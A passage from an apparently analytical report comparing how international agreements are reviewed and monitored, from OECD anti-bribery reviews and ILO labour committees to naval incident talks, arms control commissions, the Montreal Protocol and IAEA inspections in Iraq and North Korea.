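The size of the review's effect depends on why the other firms bribed more. Vietnam had recently joined the World Trade Organization, and firms could make more money there. If this would have increased bribery equally among all foreign firms without the review, Phase 3 prevented that increase among members' firms and its effect was the full 19 points. If the other firms bribed more because their competitors had stopped, the rise was leakage, and the effect on members' firms was nearer five points. About 59 per cent of foreign investors in Vietnam came from member countries, so a five-point fall among them and a 14-point rise among the rest would have left bribery by foreign firms about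 three points higher overall.

The survey also misses some ways a firm could adapt, because Jensen and Malesky deliberately measured only direct payments. The harmless items included hiring a law firm, which some firms do so that the law firm can pay the bribe and hide the cost in its bill. A firm that switched to an intermediary after 2010 would therefore appear to have stopped bribing.

### Reputation or prosecution

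Phase 3 could have worked by making firms fear prosecution at home or damage to their reputation. Prosecution did become more likely, as members opened about 80 new investigations in the four years before Phase 3 and 150 in the four years after it, though a handful of countries opened most of them. A company that a public report describes as corrupt may also have trouble finding partners or winning licences in other member countries, even if its own government does nothing.

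Jensen and Malesky separated the two explanations by comparing Japanese and South Korean firms with firms from Taiwan and Singapore. All four economies are rich and export a great deal. Only Japan and South Korea belong to the convention, and they hardly punished anyone for foreign bribery. Taiwan is a useful comparison because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations, so its absence from the convention is little evidence of its attitude to bribery. Bribery by the Japanese and South Korean firms still fell by about 21 points relative to the Taiwanese and Singaporean firms, which points to reputation rather than punishment.

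They also divided the member countries by whether they had investigated or punished any foreign bribery. Relative to non-members, bribery fell by 22.5 points among firms from countries with some enforcement and by 13.9 points among firms from countries with none. Because bribery rose among non-members, the actual change was a fall of about eight points with enforcement and hardly any change without it. Jensen and Malesky conclude that reputation can stop bribery from growing but only enforcement reduces it. That may be true, and it would fit the results from Gujarat, but the data cannot really distinguish the two estimates, because they are less than nine points apart and each has a standard error of nine or ten.

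Another difficulty is that other changes came at about the same time as Phase 3. The parties adopted new recommendations, including advice to restrict the small "facilitation payments" that some countries still allowed. Britain passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010, and the share of British firms in Vietnam that paid bribes fell from 45 to 24 per cent. Pressure under the convention helped bring about that law, so the review deserves part of the credit, but a study of firms cannot show how much the law would have achieved without further reviews.

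### Bribery by firms outside the convention

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, looked for the same pattern in 195 countries from 2000 to 2019. They started with 1,445 known or alleged cases of companies bribing foreign officials and kept only the 658 that authorities outside the company's home country had pursued first. They excluded the rest because a country that begins to investigate its own companies will uncover more cases even if bribery is declining.

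Countries entered Phase 3 in different years, which makes it less likely that a single event, such as a recession, explains the result. Six years after a country entered, its firms were involved in about one fewer bribery case a year, relative to firms from countries that had not entered. The average before Phase 3 had been 0.74 cases, so the change was about 135 per cent of the starting level. Because a country's cases cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, either bribery by its firms would otherwise have grown, or part of the change was a rise among other firms.

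To separate compliance from leakage, Crippa and colleagues measured how strongly firms from reviewed countries competed with the others in each foreign market. By their measure, two countries compete closely if they export similar goods and the rival has a large share of the market. Where there is little competition, a firm outside the convention gains nothing when a reviewed firm stops bribing, so Crippa and colleagues attribute the whole change there to compliance. They assume that the effect of compliance was just as large elsewhere and attribute any change beyond it to leakage. The table gives their estimates in cases a year for every 1,000 pairs of home and host countries.

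| Competition with firms not under Phase 3 | Total change in the gap | Fall among reviewed firms | Rise among other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| High | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

In the most competitive markets, leakage was nearly twice as large as the improvement. If this is right, the convention made bribery more common in those markets, even though every reviewed country's record improved.

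The last two columns depend heavily on the assumption of equal compliance. Busy markets where many countries compete may have started with more bribery, so reviewed firms may have had more to give up there. If they gave up 1.5 cases per 1,000 pairs in those markets instead of 0.7, leakage would fall to 0.5 and the convention would still have reduced bribery on balance. The direction of the finding is more certain than its size, because the survey in Vietnam also found a rise among outsiders using a completely different measure. However, Malesky co-wrote both studies, and the figures here count known cases rather than bribes, so firms that learned to hide their payments better would look like firms that had stopped.

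Crippa and colleagues repeated the analysis for Phase 2 and found no discernible effect. This is the best evidence here on what a review has to examine. Checking laws and institutions seems to have had little effect on how companies behaved, whereas their behaviour changed within a few years of the reviews that checked cases. The earlier rounds may still have been necessary, because a country needs a law before examiners can ask why it isn't enforced. But the result does not support the idea that an early meeting is enough by itself.

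Leakage can also weaken the agreement from inside, because firms that lose business to outsiders press their governments to relax the rules. The United States had campaigned for the convention to protect its companies from this kind of competition, but in 2025 it ordered a pause in enforcing its own foreign bribery law to help those companies compete.

### How the pressure works, and where it stops

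Most participants in the reviews think the reviews work. In 2015, 74 delegates and OECD officials answered a survey about the Working Group. About three-quarters thought it put strong peer pressure on governments, but only half thought it created much public pressure. Nine in ten delegates felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations their country had received. Fewer than 40 per cent of those invited responded, and those who did have a stake in the process, so the answers probably overstate how well it works.

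In seventeen interviews, delegates and OECD staff gave a less encouraging account of what happens after a review. The delegates who are embarrassed in Paris usually work for a justice ministry or a prosecutor. Their colleagues in the finance ministry, who may control the necessary money, do not attend and feel much less embarrassed. Some delegates said that foreign bribery was not a priority for their governments. But the threat of a repeat review, which takes up a lot of officials' time, had persuaded some countries to do at least the minimum.

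The interviews suggest that reviews have most influence when a scandal breaks. A government that suddenly needs to act already has a list of the gaps in its laws, and officials who wanted reform can cite it against reluctant colleagues. This helps explain why the record is uneven. By the OECD's count, 21 of the 44 countries that were then parties had never concluded a foreign bribery case.

### Letting workers and employers report

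Businesses and private organisations can speak to the examiners in the OECD reviews, but no study has isolated what they add. The contribution of outside groups should be easier to isolate at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that sets labour standards, because two of its committees monitor the same countries in different ways. A committee of experts relies mainly on governments' own reports, while the Committee on Freedom of Association takes complaints from unions, employers' associations and private organisations.

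*International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma 2025) compares the effects of the two committees on the right to organise and bargain collectively in 177 states between 1985 and 2012. The data include more than 1,500 requests for information from the expert committee and about 8,000 reports on more than 3,000 complaints. Because both committees belong to the ILO, the comparison holds constant the organisation's budget, reputation and subject, all of which would differ between the ILO and, say, a nuclear agency.

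Ma distinguishes institutional compliance, which means changes to laws, regulations and procedures, from behavioural compliance, which means changes in how officials and employers treat workers. A government can show either kind without the other. It may pass a law that protects union organisers but let the police go on arresting them, or it may stop the arrests but leave the old law in place.

| Main source of information | Institutional compliance | Behavioural compliance |
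|---|---|---|
| Governments' own reports | Improved | No improvement found |
| Complaints from unions, employers and others | Improved | Improved |

Ma's explanation is that a committee can only correct problems it knows about. A government will send in the text of its new labour code, and experts can point out where it falls short, but the government is unlikely to mention that a factory dismissed the leaders of a strike. A union will report the dismissals, and the committee can then ask for those workers to get their jobs back. Unions and private organisations also have reason to be accurate, because a false complaint would make the committee less likely to believe their next one.

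However, complaints do not arrive at random. Workers need some freedom and organisation to complain to the ILO, and these may lead to better treatment even without its involvement. Complaints may also follow unusually bad episodes, after which conditions would probably have improved anyway. The contrast between the committees is also less sharp than the table implies, since workers' and employers' representatives sit on another ILO committee that examines governments' reports, as Dai described. Ma's study is a working paper. It compares two kinds of monitoring, so it does not show directly what happened when one replaced the other. Still, it suggests that an outside agency achieves more when people who see the conduct first-hand can contact it.

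### Export quotas for better factories

The 1999 textile agreement between the United States and Cambodia attached a reward to outside monitoring. The United States, which then limited clothing imports by quota, offered to raise Cambodia's quota by up to 14 per cent a year if working conditions in the garment industry substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and core international standards. The two governments also agreed to consult on labour standards at least twice a year. This is one of the few agreements with both frequent joint review and monitoring by an outside agency.

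The monitoring agency was the ILO, which was not a party to the agreement. From 2001, its inspectors visited factories, worked through a long checklist and published what they found. The United States, which was a party, then did the verification by deciding whether Cambodia had earned the increase, so the inspectors never had to set the reward.

The reward went to the whole country, so a factory that ignored the law could have profited from the others' compliance. Cambodia therefore let factories export under the quota only if they accepted inspection. In the first years, the ILO's reports recorded progress in areas such as paying wages correctly, but excessive overtime remained common.

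The reward for compliance ended with the quotas at the beginning of 2005, but the inspections continued under the name Better Factories Cambodia. Later analyses of the inspection records suggest that most of the gains lasted, whereas conditions should have worsened if factories had complied only for the reward. Progress seems to have slowed after late 2006, when the ILO stopped naming factories with persistent violations. The ILO resumed publishing results by factory in 2014.

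Incentives still backed the monitoring. Cambodia continued to require exporters to accept inspection, and foreign clothing brands that feared a scandal could use the results to choose suppliers. Ma, in a case study of Cambodia, likewise stresses that the ILO used what it learned to engage audiences abroad. The larger weakness of the evidence is that all the exporters were inspected, so Cambodia had no similar uninspected factories for comparison. The reward and the inspections were also part of the same package, so their effects on the early improvement cannot be separated.

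### Reporting on torture

Torture is a harder case, because governments commit it themselves and no importer rewards them for stopping. Each state must submit a report within a year of the Convention against Torture taking effect for it, and another every four years. A committee of ten independent experts reads each report, questions the government's delegation and publishes its conclusions. The first check comes early, but outside experts carry it out, so it is not a joint review by the parties.

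Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, collected data on states' reports and related them to how widespread torture was. They found that taking part in repeated reporting and review was associated with less torture. They also found signs of how the process might work within countries. Private organisations sent the committee their own "shadow" reports, newspapers covered the reviews, and legislators took up the subject.

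Since the committee cannot punish anyone, this gives some support to the managerial view and to the idea that publicity matters. But a government that reports conscientiously may already have decided to reform its police. Also, because torture is secret, closer scrutiny may uncover more of it, which would make the process look less effective than it is.

The label "self-reporting" is a little misleading for the torture convention, which Ma counts among the regimes that accept information from individuals and private organisations. That makes it closer to the ILO's complaints committee than to a regime that relies only on government reports. The two studies therefore agree more than they first appear to.

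### The comparisons side by side

The table sets out what each comparison can say about the two clauses.

| Study or agreement | Clause | Comparison | Outcome measure | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and Malesky | Joint review with visits and published reports | Firms from member and other countries in Vietnam, before and after 2010 | Bribes paid at registration, from a list experiment | 19.3 points lower relative to other firms; about 5 points lower in itself | Other firms may have bribed more because of the convention |
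| Crippa and colleagues | The same | Countries before and after entering Phase 3, and countries not in it | Bribery cases first pursued outside the firm's home country | About one case a year fewer per country after six years, relative to others; leakage in competitive markets | Size of leakage rests on assuming equal compliance everywhere |
| Ma | Outside agency, with and without complaints from third parties | Two ILO committees, 177 states, 1985–2012 | Labour laws and treatment of workers | Laws improved under both; treatment improved only with complaints | Complaints come from places where workers can organise |
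| US-Cambodia textile agreement | Outside agency, regular consultations and a trade reward | Factories over time, during and after the quotas | ILO inspection records | Conditions improved, and most gains seem to have outlasted the quotas | No uninspected exporters to compare |
| Creamer and Simmons | Repeated self-reporting and review by outside experts | States with more and less participation in the cycle | How widespread torture was | Less torture with participation | Governments that report may already be reforming |

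## Case histories of review by the parties themselves

Case histories can show how a review led to a change in conduct, but not how often this happens. Much of the evidence also comes from officials who ran the review meetings and had reason to judge them favorably.

The seven arrangements below differ most in how soon the parties first met.

| Arrangement | First review | Time after the agreement took effect | Later reviews |
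|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1973 | Just under a year | Yearly |
| US-China maritime consultation agreement | 1998 | Under a year | Yearly |
| Standing Consultative Commission (ABM Treaty) | 1973 | Under a year | At least twice a year |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | 2011 | A few months | At least twice a year |
| Montreal Protocol | May 1989 | Four months | Yearly, with scientific assessments at least every four years |
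| US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement | Due July 2026 | Six years | Every six years if the parties extend it, otherwise yearly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | May 1975 | Five years | Every five years |

### How the two navies began

In 1967, American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, says the collisions only dented the ships, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that captains might in future use their weapons. The head of the Soviet navy replied that it was not hard to imagine what would follow if warships shot at each other whenever they collided. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from publicity.

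The Soviet side wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the parties could return to the question later. The prospect of later reviews therefore helped the two sides reach an agreement. But they never settled the question in those reviews, and Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016 and 2017.

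*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) describes how Vice Admiral Weinel prepared the American delegation for the first review. He told its members not to boast, to take no interest in Soviet secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. This reduced the danger, central to Coe and Vaynman's theory, that checking an agreement becomes a way of spying. Luck also helped, because the Soviet delegation's luggage missed a connecting flight. For reasons he never understood, Weinel told Admiral Alekseyev that the Americans were still searching it. Alekseyev took this for candour and praised Weinel's honesty throughout the visit.

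### Did incidents become less frequent?

The figure most often given for the agreement's success is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. It appears in Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), which takes it from an article by a retired American admiral. But the Naval Historical Foundation's *Russian Spy Ship off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories* (2017) mentions a 1972 study that examined 79 cases over six years, or about 13 a year. Comparing that rate with Pedrozo's later figure of 40 would suggest that incidents had tripled.

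The two sources presumably counted different things. One may include every uncomfortably close approach, and the other only encounters serious enough for a detailed report. A comparison is reliable only if somebody applied the same definition, with equal diligence, before and after 1972. Officials who took part agree that incidents became rarer. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, as saying in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The evidence that incidents declined is therefore fairly good, but the size of the decline is not well established.

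American combat in Vietnam, which had brought American and Soviet ships close together, also ended in 1973, and relations between the two governments were improving. The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 is a better test because it made incidents more likely. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, but Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. The war came only five months after the first review, though, so the lack of serious incidents may owe more to the new rules than to the meetings.

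### From complaint to changed practice

Lehman also said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual review meeting "and those practices stopped". He said too that the Soviets complained about how American aircraft approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Winkler (2022) reports both remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Lehman did not say which Soviet practices he meant, and he was speaking for a navy that wanted to keep the agreement. But he also favoured a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to flatter it.

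The 1980 annual review went ahead even though the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier. Before the review, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser at the Pentagon objected that the Soviets could then claim the United States had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. He added that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Pentagon refused to postpone, and the Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainments.

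The automatic annual date was important because postponing the meeting would have breached the agreement, and an official could use that to argue for going. If the agreement had called for consultations only "as mutually agreed", as the missile-launch notification agreement does, the Americans could have stayed at home without breaking any promise.

Three years later, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner near Sakhalin, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel set up by the agreement, and the Soviets then stopped, according to the American commander in the Pacific. At the 1984 review, American officers found their counterparts unusually conciliatory and open about what had happened. The protest had ended the harassment months before the review, so the review helped only to repair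 relations.

The Soviet navy had its own reasons to preserve the agreement. A member of the American delegation told Winkler that Soviet naval officers valued it because dealing directly with the US Navy set their service apart from the others. This motive is missing from theories that treat a state as a single actor. An annual meeting can create a group of officials on each side whose standing depends on its success and who will argue at home for better behaviour.

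### A deliberate collision

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron off Crimea. The American ships were sailing through Soviet territorial waters to assert the right of "innocent passage", which lets foreign ships cross a state's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. The Soviet government held that warships needed its permission to do so. The crews on both sides were following their governments' orders, so there was no misunderstanding for a review to clear up.

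Griffiths gives the annual consultation much of the credit for the governments' joint statement of September 1989, which said that warships may make such a passage without permission or advance notice. At the consultation, four months after the collision, admirals from the two navies discussed it frankly and made recommendations to their governments. Pedrozo attributes the statement to the two countries' shared interest in freedom of navigation, since both had large navies that sailed the world's oceans. Reaching the statement also took several more rounds of talks in Moscow and Washington.

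These explanations are compatible, but the dispute over fixed distances suggests that interests mattered more. The navies could discuss both fixed distances and innocent passage at the same kind of meeting, but they settled only innocent passage, the one on which their interests had converged.

### Meetings continue, close passes return

The consultations continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, although the U.S. Naval Institute notes breaks of several years. The two navies met in June 2016 and July 2017. They did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, but met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. Winkler thought in 2022 that the war might justify withdrawing from such agreements, but pointed out that the negotiators had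 designed them for times of tension.

The meetings did not keep Russian aircraft at a safe distance in those years. In April 2016, two attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017, another passed within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter at more than 500 knots. That November, four months after the Newport review, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. The Americans had good photographs and video, but the agreement does not specify whether 200 yards is too close, so even with better evidence of what happened, the two sides could still disagree about whether it was a violation.

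### Consultation without rules: the United States and China

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings on safety at sea, but it does not contain rules like those of 1972 about how ships and aircraft must behave. It also did not set radio frequencies or codes for crews to use when talking to each other. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* repeats a description of it as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking".

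The agreement's first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days until ambassadors negotiated their release. The two sides did not take the matter to a special meeting under the agreement until September, and a working group took it up in December.

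Griffiths argues that an arrangement like the Soviet-American one would have helped at each stage. The pilots could have spoken by radio, their headquarters could have exchanged urgent messages, and officers could later have established the facts in private. He concedes that good flying alone would have prevented the collision, and he thinks the Chinese pilot made an error. His argument is therefore more convincing about the political crisis afterwards than about the accident.

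Pedrozo, who was a legal adviser in investigations under the 1998 agreement, disagrees that the Soviet model would work with China. China claims the right to forbid foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls the resources, and the United States rejects that claim. At a review, the Americans would complain that a Chinese ship had come too close, and the Chinese would reply that the American ship should not have been there. The Black Sea case shows that two navies can discuss an incident usefully while their governments disagree about the law, as Griffiths hopes. But it does not show that they can prevent the next one if neither government will change its position.

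Pedrozo reports that after 2001 Chinese fighters intercepted American planes more safely and the Chinese navy harassed American ships less. Vessels from China's oceanographic and fisheries agencies took over more of the harassment, and civilian boats later joined them. In March 2009, two civilian vessels tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency halt. According to Pedrozo, government vessels directed them.

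This looks like leakage, although Pedrozo links the change of vessels to new Chinese legal arguments, not to the consultation agreement. Either way, the two navies could have recorded steady progress in a review between them while total harassment stayed the same. Adding the Soviet-American protocol of 1973 would not have solved this, because it forbids warships to simulate attacks on civilian ships but does not govern how civilian ships behave.

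Disputes unrelated to safety at sea have also disrupted the meetings. In August 2022, China cancelled them in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the two sides resumed them in April 2024. The Pentagon had faced a similar choice in 1980 and went ahead with its meeting with the Soviets. One difference is that the Soviet-American meetings had by then produced results that each navy wanted to keep, while the US-China meetings had produced much less, so China lost little by cancelling them.

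### Private disputes about missiles

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against ballistic missiles and set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about compliance. American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva and could not publish their proceedings unless both agreed. The commission also dealt with the SALT I agreement on strategic missiles, signed on the same day as the treaty.

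SALT I allowed the Soviet Union to add missiles on new submarines if it dismantled older launchers on land. In 1976, the Soviet delegation privately admitted that it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 of them. It agreed to finish within a few months and to begin no sea trials of further replacement submarines until then. American satellites could check that it did so. This case is close to the managerial view of how breaches happen. In another case, the United States complained that the Soviets appeared to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. The activity soon stopped.

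The commission was much less successful with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States discovered it by satellite in 1983, and the Soviet delegation maintained that it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in early 1984, so a quiet correction was no longer possible. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. By then, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement to reduce strategic weapons, and the United States had made the radar an obstacle to one.

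These disputes differed partly in how much had to be given up to resolve them. Finishing some demolition work late or ending a series of tests is a small sacrifice compared with abandoning a huge, nearly complete radar. Despite six years of meetings, the Soviet Union did not agree to give up the radar until it had something to gain. The commission lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

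### New START and the limits of good data

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes two generations of arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow. Under the earlier ones, each side monitored the other with satellites and presumably spies. Under the later ones, including New START, each side also declared the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons and inspected the other's bases. Baker finds no known major failure of monitoring under this stronger system, though a successful violation might remain unknown.

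New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and took effect in February 2011. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had far more information than its predecessor, because the two sides carried out 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications, for example when a missile moved between bases. Officers could use this information to resolve practical questions, such as how to identify equipment during an inspection, without arguing about whether the equipment existed.

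The commission left some disputes unresolved. The United States had altered some bombers and submarine launch tubes and said they no longer counted towards the treaty's limits because they could not carry or launch nuclear weapons. Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. The commission discussed this for years without resolving it, but both governments kept carrying out the treaty and extended it by five years in 2021.

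The collapse began in March 2020, when the United States and Russia paused inspections because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused access and complained that sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission a day before it was due to open in Cairo. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons, but the United States could no longer check this by inspection.

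The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the two countries now have no arms control agreement for the first time since 1972, although more modest agreements to announce missile launches in advance have lasted. The narrow purpose of these agreements may not be why they lasted, because they also put much less strain on the parties. Telling the other side about a test launch takes little effort and protects both from a false alarm. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that the same format would preserve a demanding limit on weapons.

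### Reviews that tightened the rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol review whether its rules are still adequate as well as whether each party is following them. From 1990, they had to assess the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. The original 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990, the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could tighten limits on chemicals already covered without waiting for every state to ratify an amendment.

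The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, a smaller body of ten members elected from among the parties, deals with individual breaches and meets about twice a year. A state may report itself if it expects to miss a target, which is unusual in a compliance procedure. In 1995, Russia told the other parties that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The committee questioned Russia about its plans, and the parties recommended international help on the condition that Russia report its progress. They also restricted its exports of controlled chemicals, over Russian objections. Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000, using foreign money to close the plants.

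Russia needed more than discussion among ten governments to become able to comply. Aid addressed its lack of money, and the committee gave donors a plan against which to measure the results. Export restrictions also made it harder to profit from the delay. The case supports parts of both the managerial and the enforcement views, but gives less support to review without either help or consequences. The procedure can address only breaches that somebody has noticed, and outside scientists, not the committee, first detected the later illegal production of CFC-11.

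### When a review becomes a bargaining round

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada took effect on 1 July 2020 for a term of sixteen years. Under its joint review clause, each government states on the sixth anniversary whether it wishes to extend the agreement for a new sixteen-year term. If all three agree, it runs to 2042. If any of them does not, it still runs to 2036, but the parties must meet every year until they agree to extend it or the term ends.

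A government that refuses to extend the agreement keeps all its rights for ten more years and can change its mind at any annual review. But the uncertainty may be expensive for others. A car maker that needs fifteen years to recover the cost of a factory in Mexico would have to consider possible tariffs in the last five. Canada and Mexico send most of their exports to the United States, so they have more to fear from this uncertainty than it does. The clause therefore gives the United States a reason to withhold its consent and ask for concessions, even if the other two have complied fully.

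Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, identifies a related danger in any agreement that ends on a fixed date unless the parties vote to renew it. Companies and other interested groups can concentrate their lobbying around that date. A compliance review is easier to protect from this pressure if the agreement's continuation does not depend on the review's outcome.

In 1995, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide how long it would last. They extended it indefinitely, and in return Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The parties have argued over the resolution ever since. In 2015, the review conference failed because the United States, Britain and Canada would not accept its plan for a meeting on the proposed zone.

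The conferences also work by consensus, so a single state can block a final document. In 2022, Russia alone rejected the text because of passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its forces occupied. Of the ten conferences from 1975 to 2022, only four agreed on a final document that reviewed the treaty as a whole. The conferences, held every five years, spend four weeks on subjects from disarmament to power stations, so almost any international dispute can come up.

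Counting documents probably understates what the reviews achieve, because states can clarify their positions or make promises even at a conference that produces none. The treaty's obligations also remain in place after a failed conference, and the IAEA's inspectors continue their work. A similar failure would be more serious under an agreement whose parties had no other regular source of information.

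### What the useful reviews had in common

A narrow technical remit helped the US and Soviet navies keep meeting in 1980. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the two sides could discuss the conduct of ships without settling anything else. Griffiths adds that these meetings work best when naval officers lead the delegations and diplomats only advise. The US-China agreement was also narrow and technical, but it had no rules of conduct, so its meetings had no standard by which to judge an incident.

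Privacy made it easier for the Soviet Union to admit that it was late in dismantling launchers. It also makes these bodies' success hard to verify, since outsiders mostly rely on the memories of delegates. The Montreal Protocol's parties publicly name states that have missed their targets, and the procedure still works. So confidential meetings may be necessary when military secrets are involved, but not for every kind of shortfall.

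New START combined a limited remit with private meetings, scheduled sessions and more data than any of the other arrangements. Even so, Russia stopped attending the commission's meetings once it decided that its wider relationship with the United States mattered more. American inspectors also lost their access, and the treaty gave no outside body the right to inspect in their place.

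## Case histories of monitoring by outside agencies

An outside agency may be able to keep inspecting when relations between the parties break down, whereas Russia barred American inspectors under New START. But its inspections change conduct only if the agency detects a breach, other governments believe it, somebody acts, and the offending state then changes course. If each of these steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, all four would happen about 41 per cent of the time, or about 51 per cent if detection were certain.

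| Case | Did outside monitors find the breach? | Did governments believe them? | Did anyone act? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | – | – | – |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Yes, with intelligence and very wide access | Yes | Yes, the Security Council | Yes |
| North Korea, 1992–1994 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, the United States made a deal | Partly, for eight years |
| Iran's undeclared material, from 2019 | Yes | Mostly | Slowly | No |
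| Syria, from 2013 | Partly | Mostly, but not Russia | Weakly | Partly |
| CFC-11, from 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes, China | Yes |

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Hardly any of the IAEA's verification activities make the news, though Leklem and Maheshwari put the number at about 3,000 a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

### Iraq: the buildings next door

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at the same complex and at undeclared sites. The inspectors' job was to check Iraq's declarations. They could in theory request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but they had no information about where to look.

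The long gaps between inspections were also a problem. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding, and much of the work could have taken place between two inspections. The American-led bombing of January 1991 ended the programme.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and to let inspectors go anywhere. A defector described equipment for enriching uranium, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme the next month. The IAEA then destroyed or removed what remained, and by 1998 it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a nuclear weapon. Nuclear inspection and disarmament succeeded,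 but only after Iraq had lost a war and while it was under severe sanctions, conditions that few agreements can count on.

The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and Britain, which did not believe the agency, invaded within two weeks. American search teams later confirmed that the programme had not been revived. Iraq's earlier concealment and the four years without inspectors had made this hard to demonstrate before the war.

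### North Korea: dating the plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and was required to bring a safeguards agreement into force within eighteen months. It took more than six years, and nobody penalised the delay. When inspectors arrived in May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel once, in 1990.

The inspectors took samples and worked out when North Korea had separated the plutonium. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium. Separation removes the americium already there, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation happened. After one year, about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has become americium, and after three years about 14 per cent. The North Korean samples differed in age, which suggested at least three separations over several years, and therefore possibly more plutonium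 than North Korea had declared.

American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste stores, whose contents could have settled the question. In February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. In 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors record where each rod had been, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence.

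The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under an October 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, with IAEA inspectors present, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years but collapsed when the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the NPT the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

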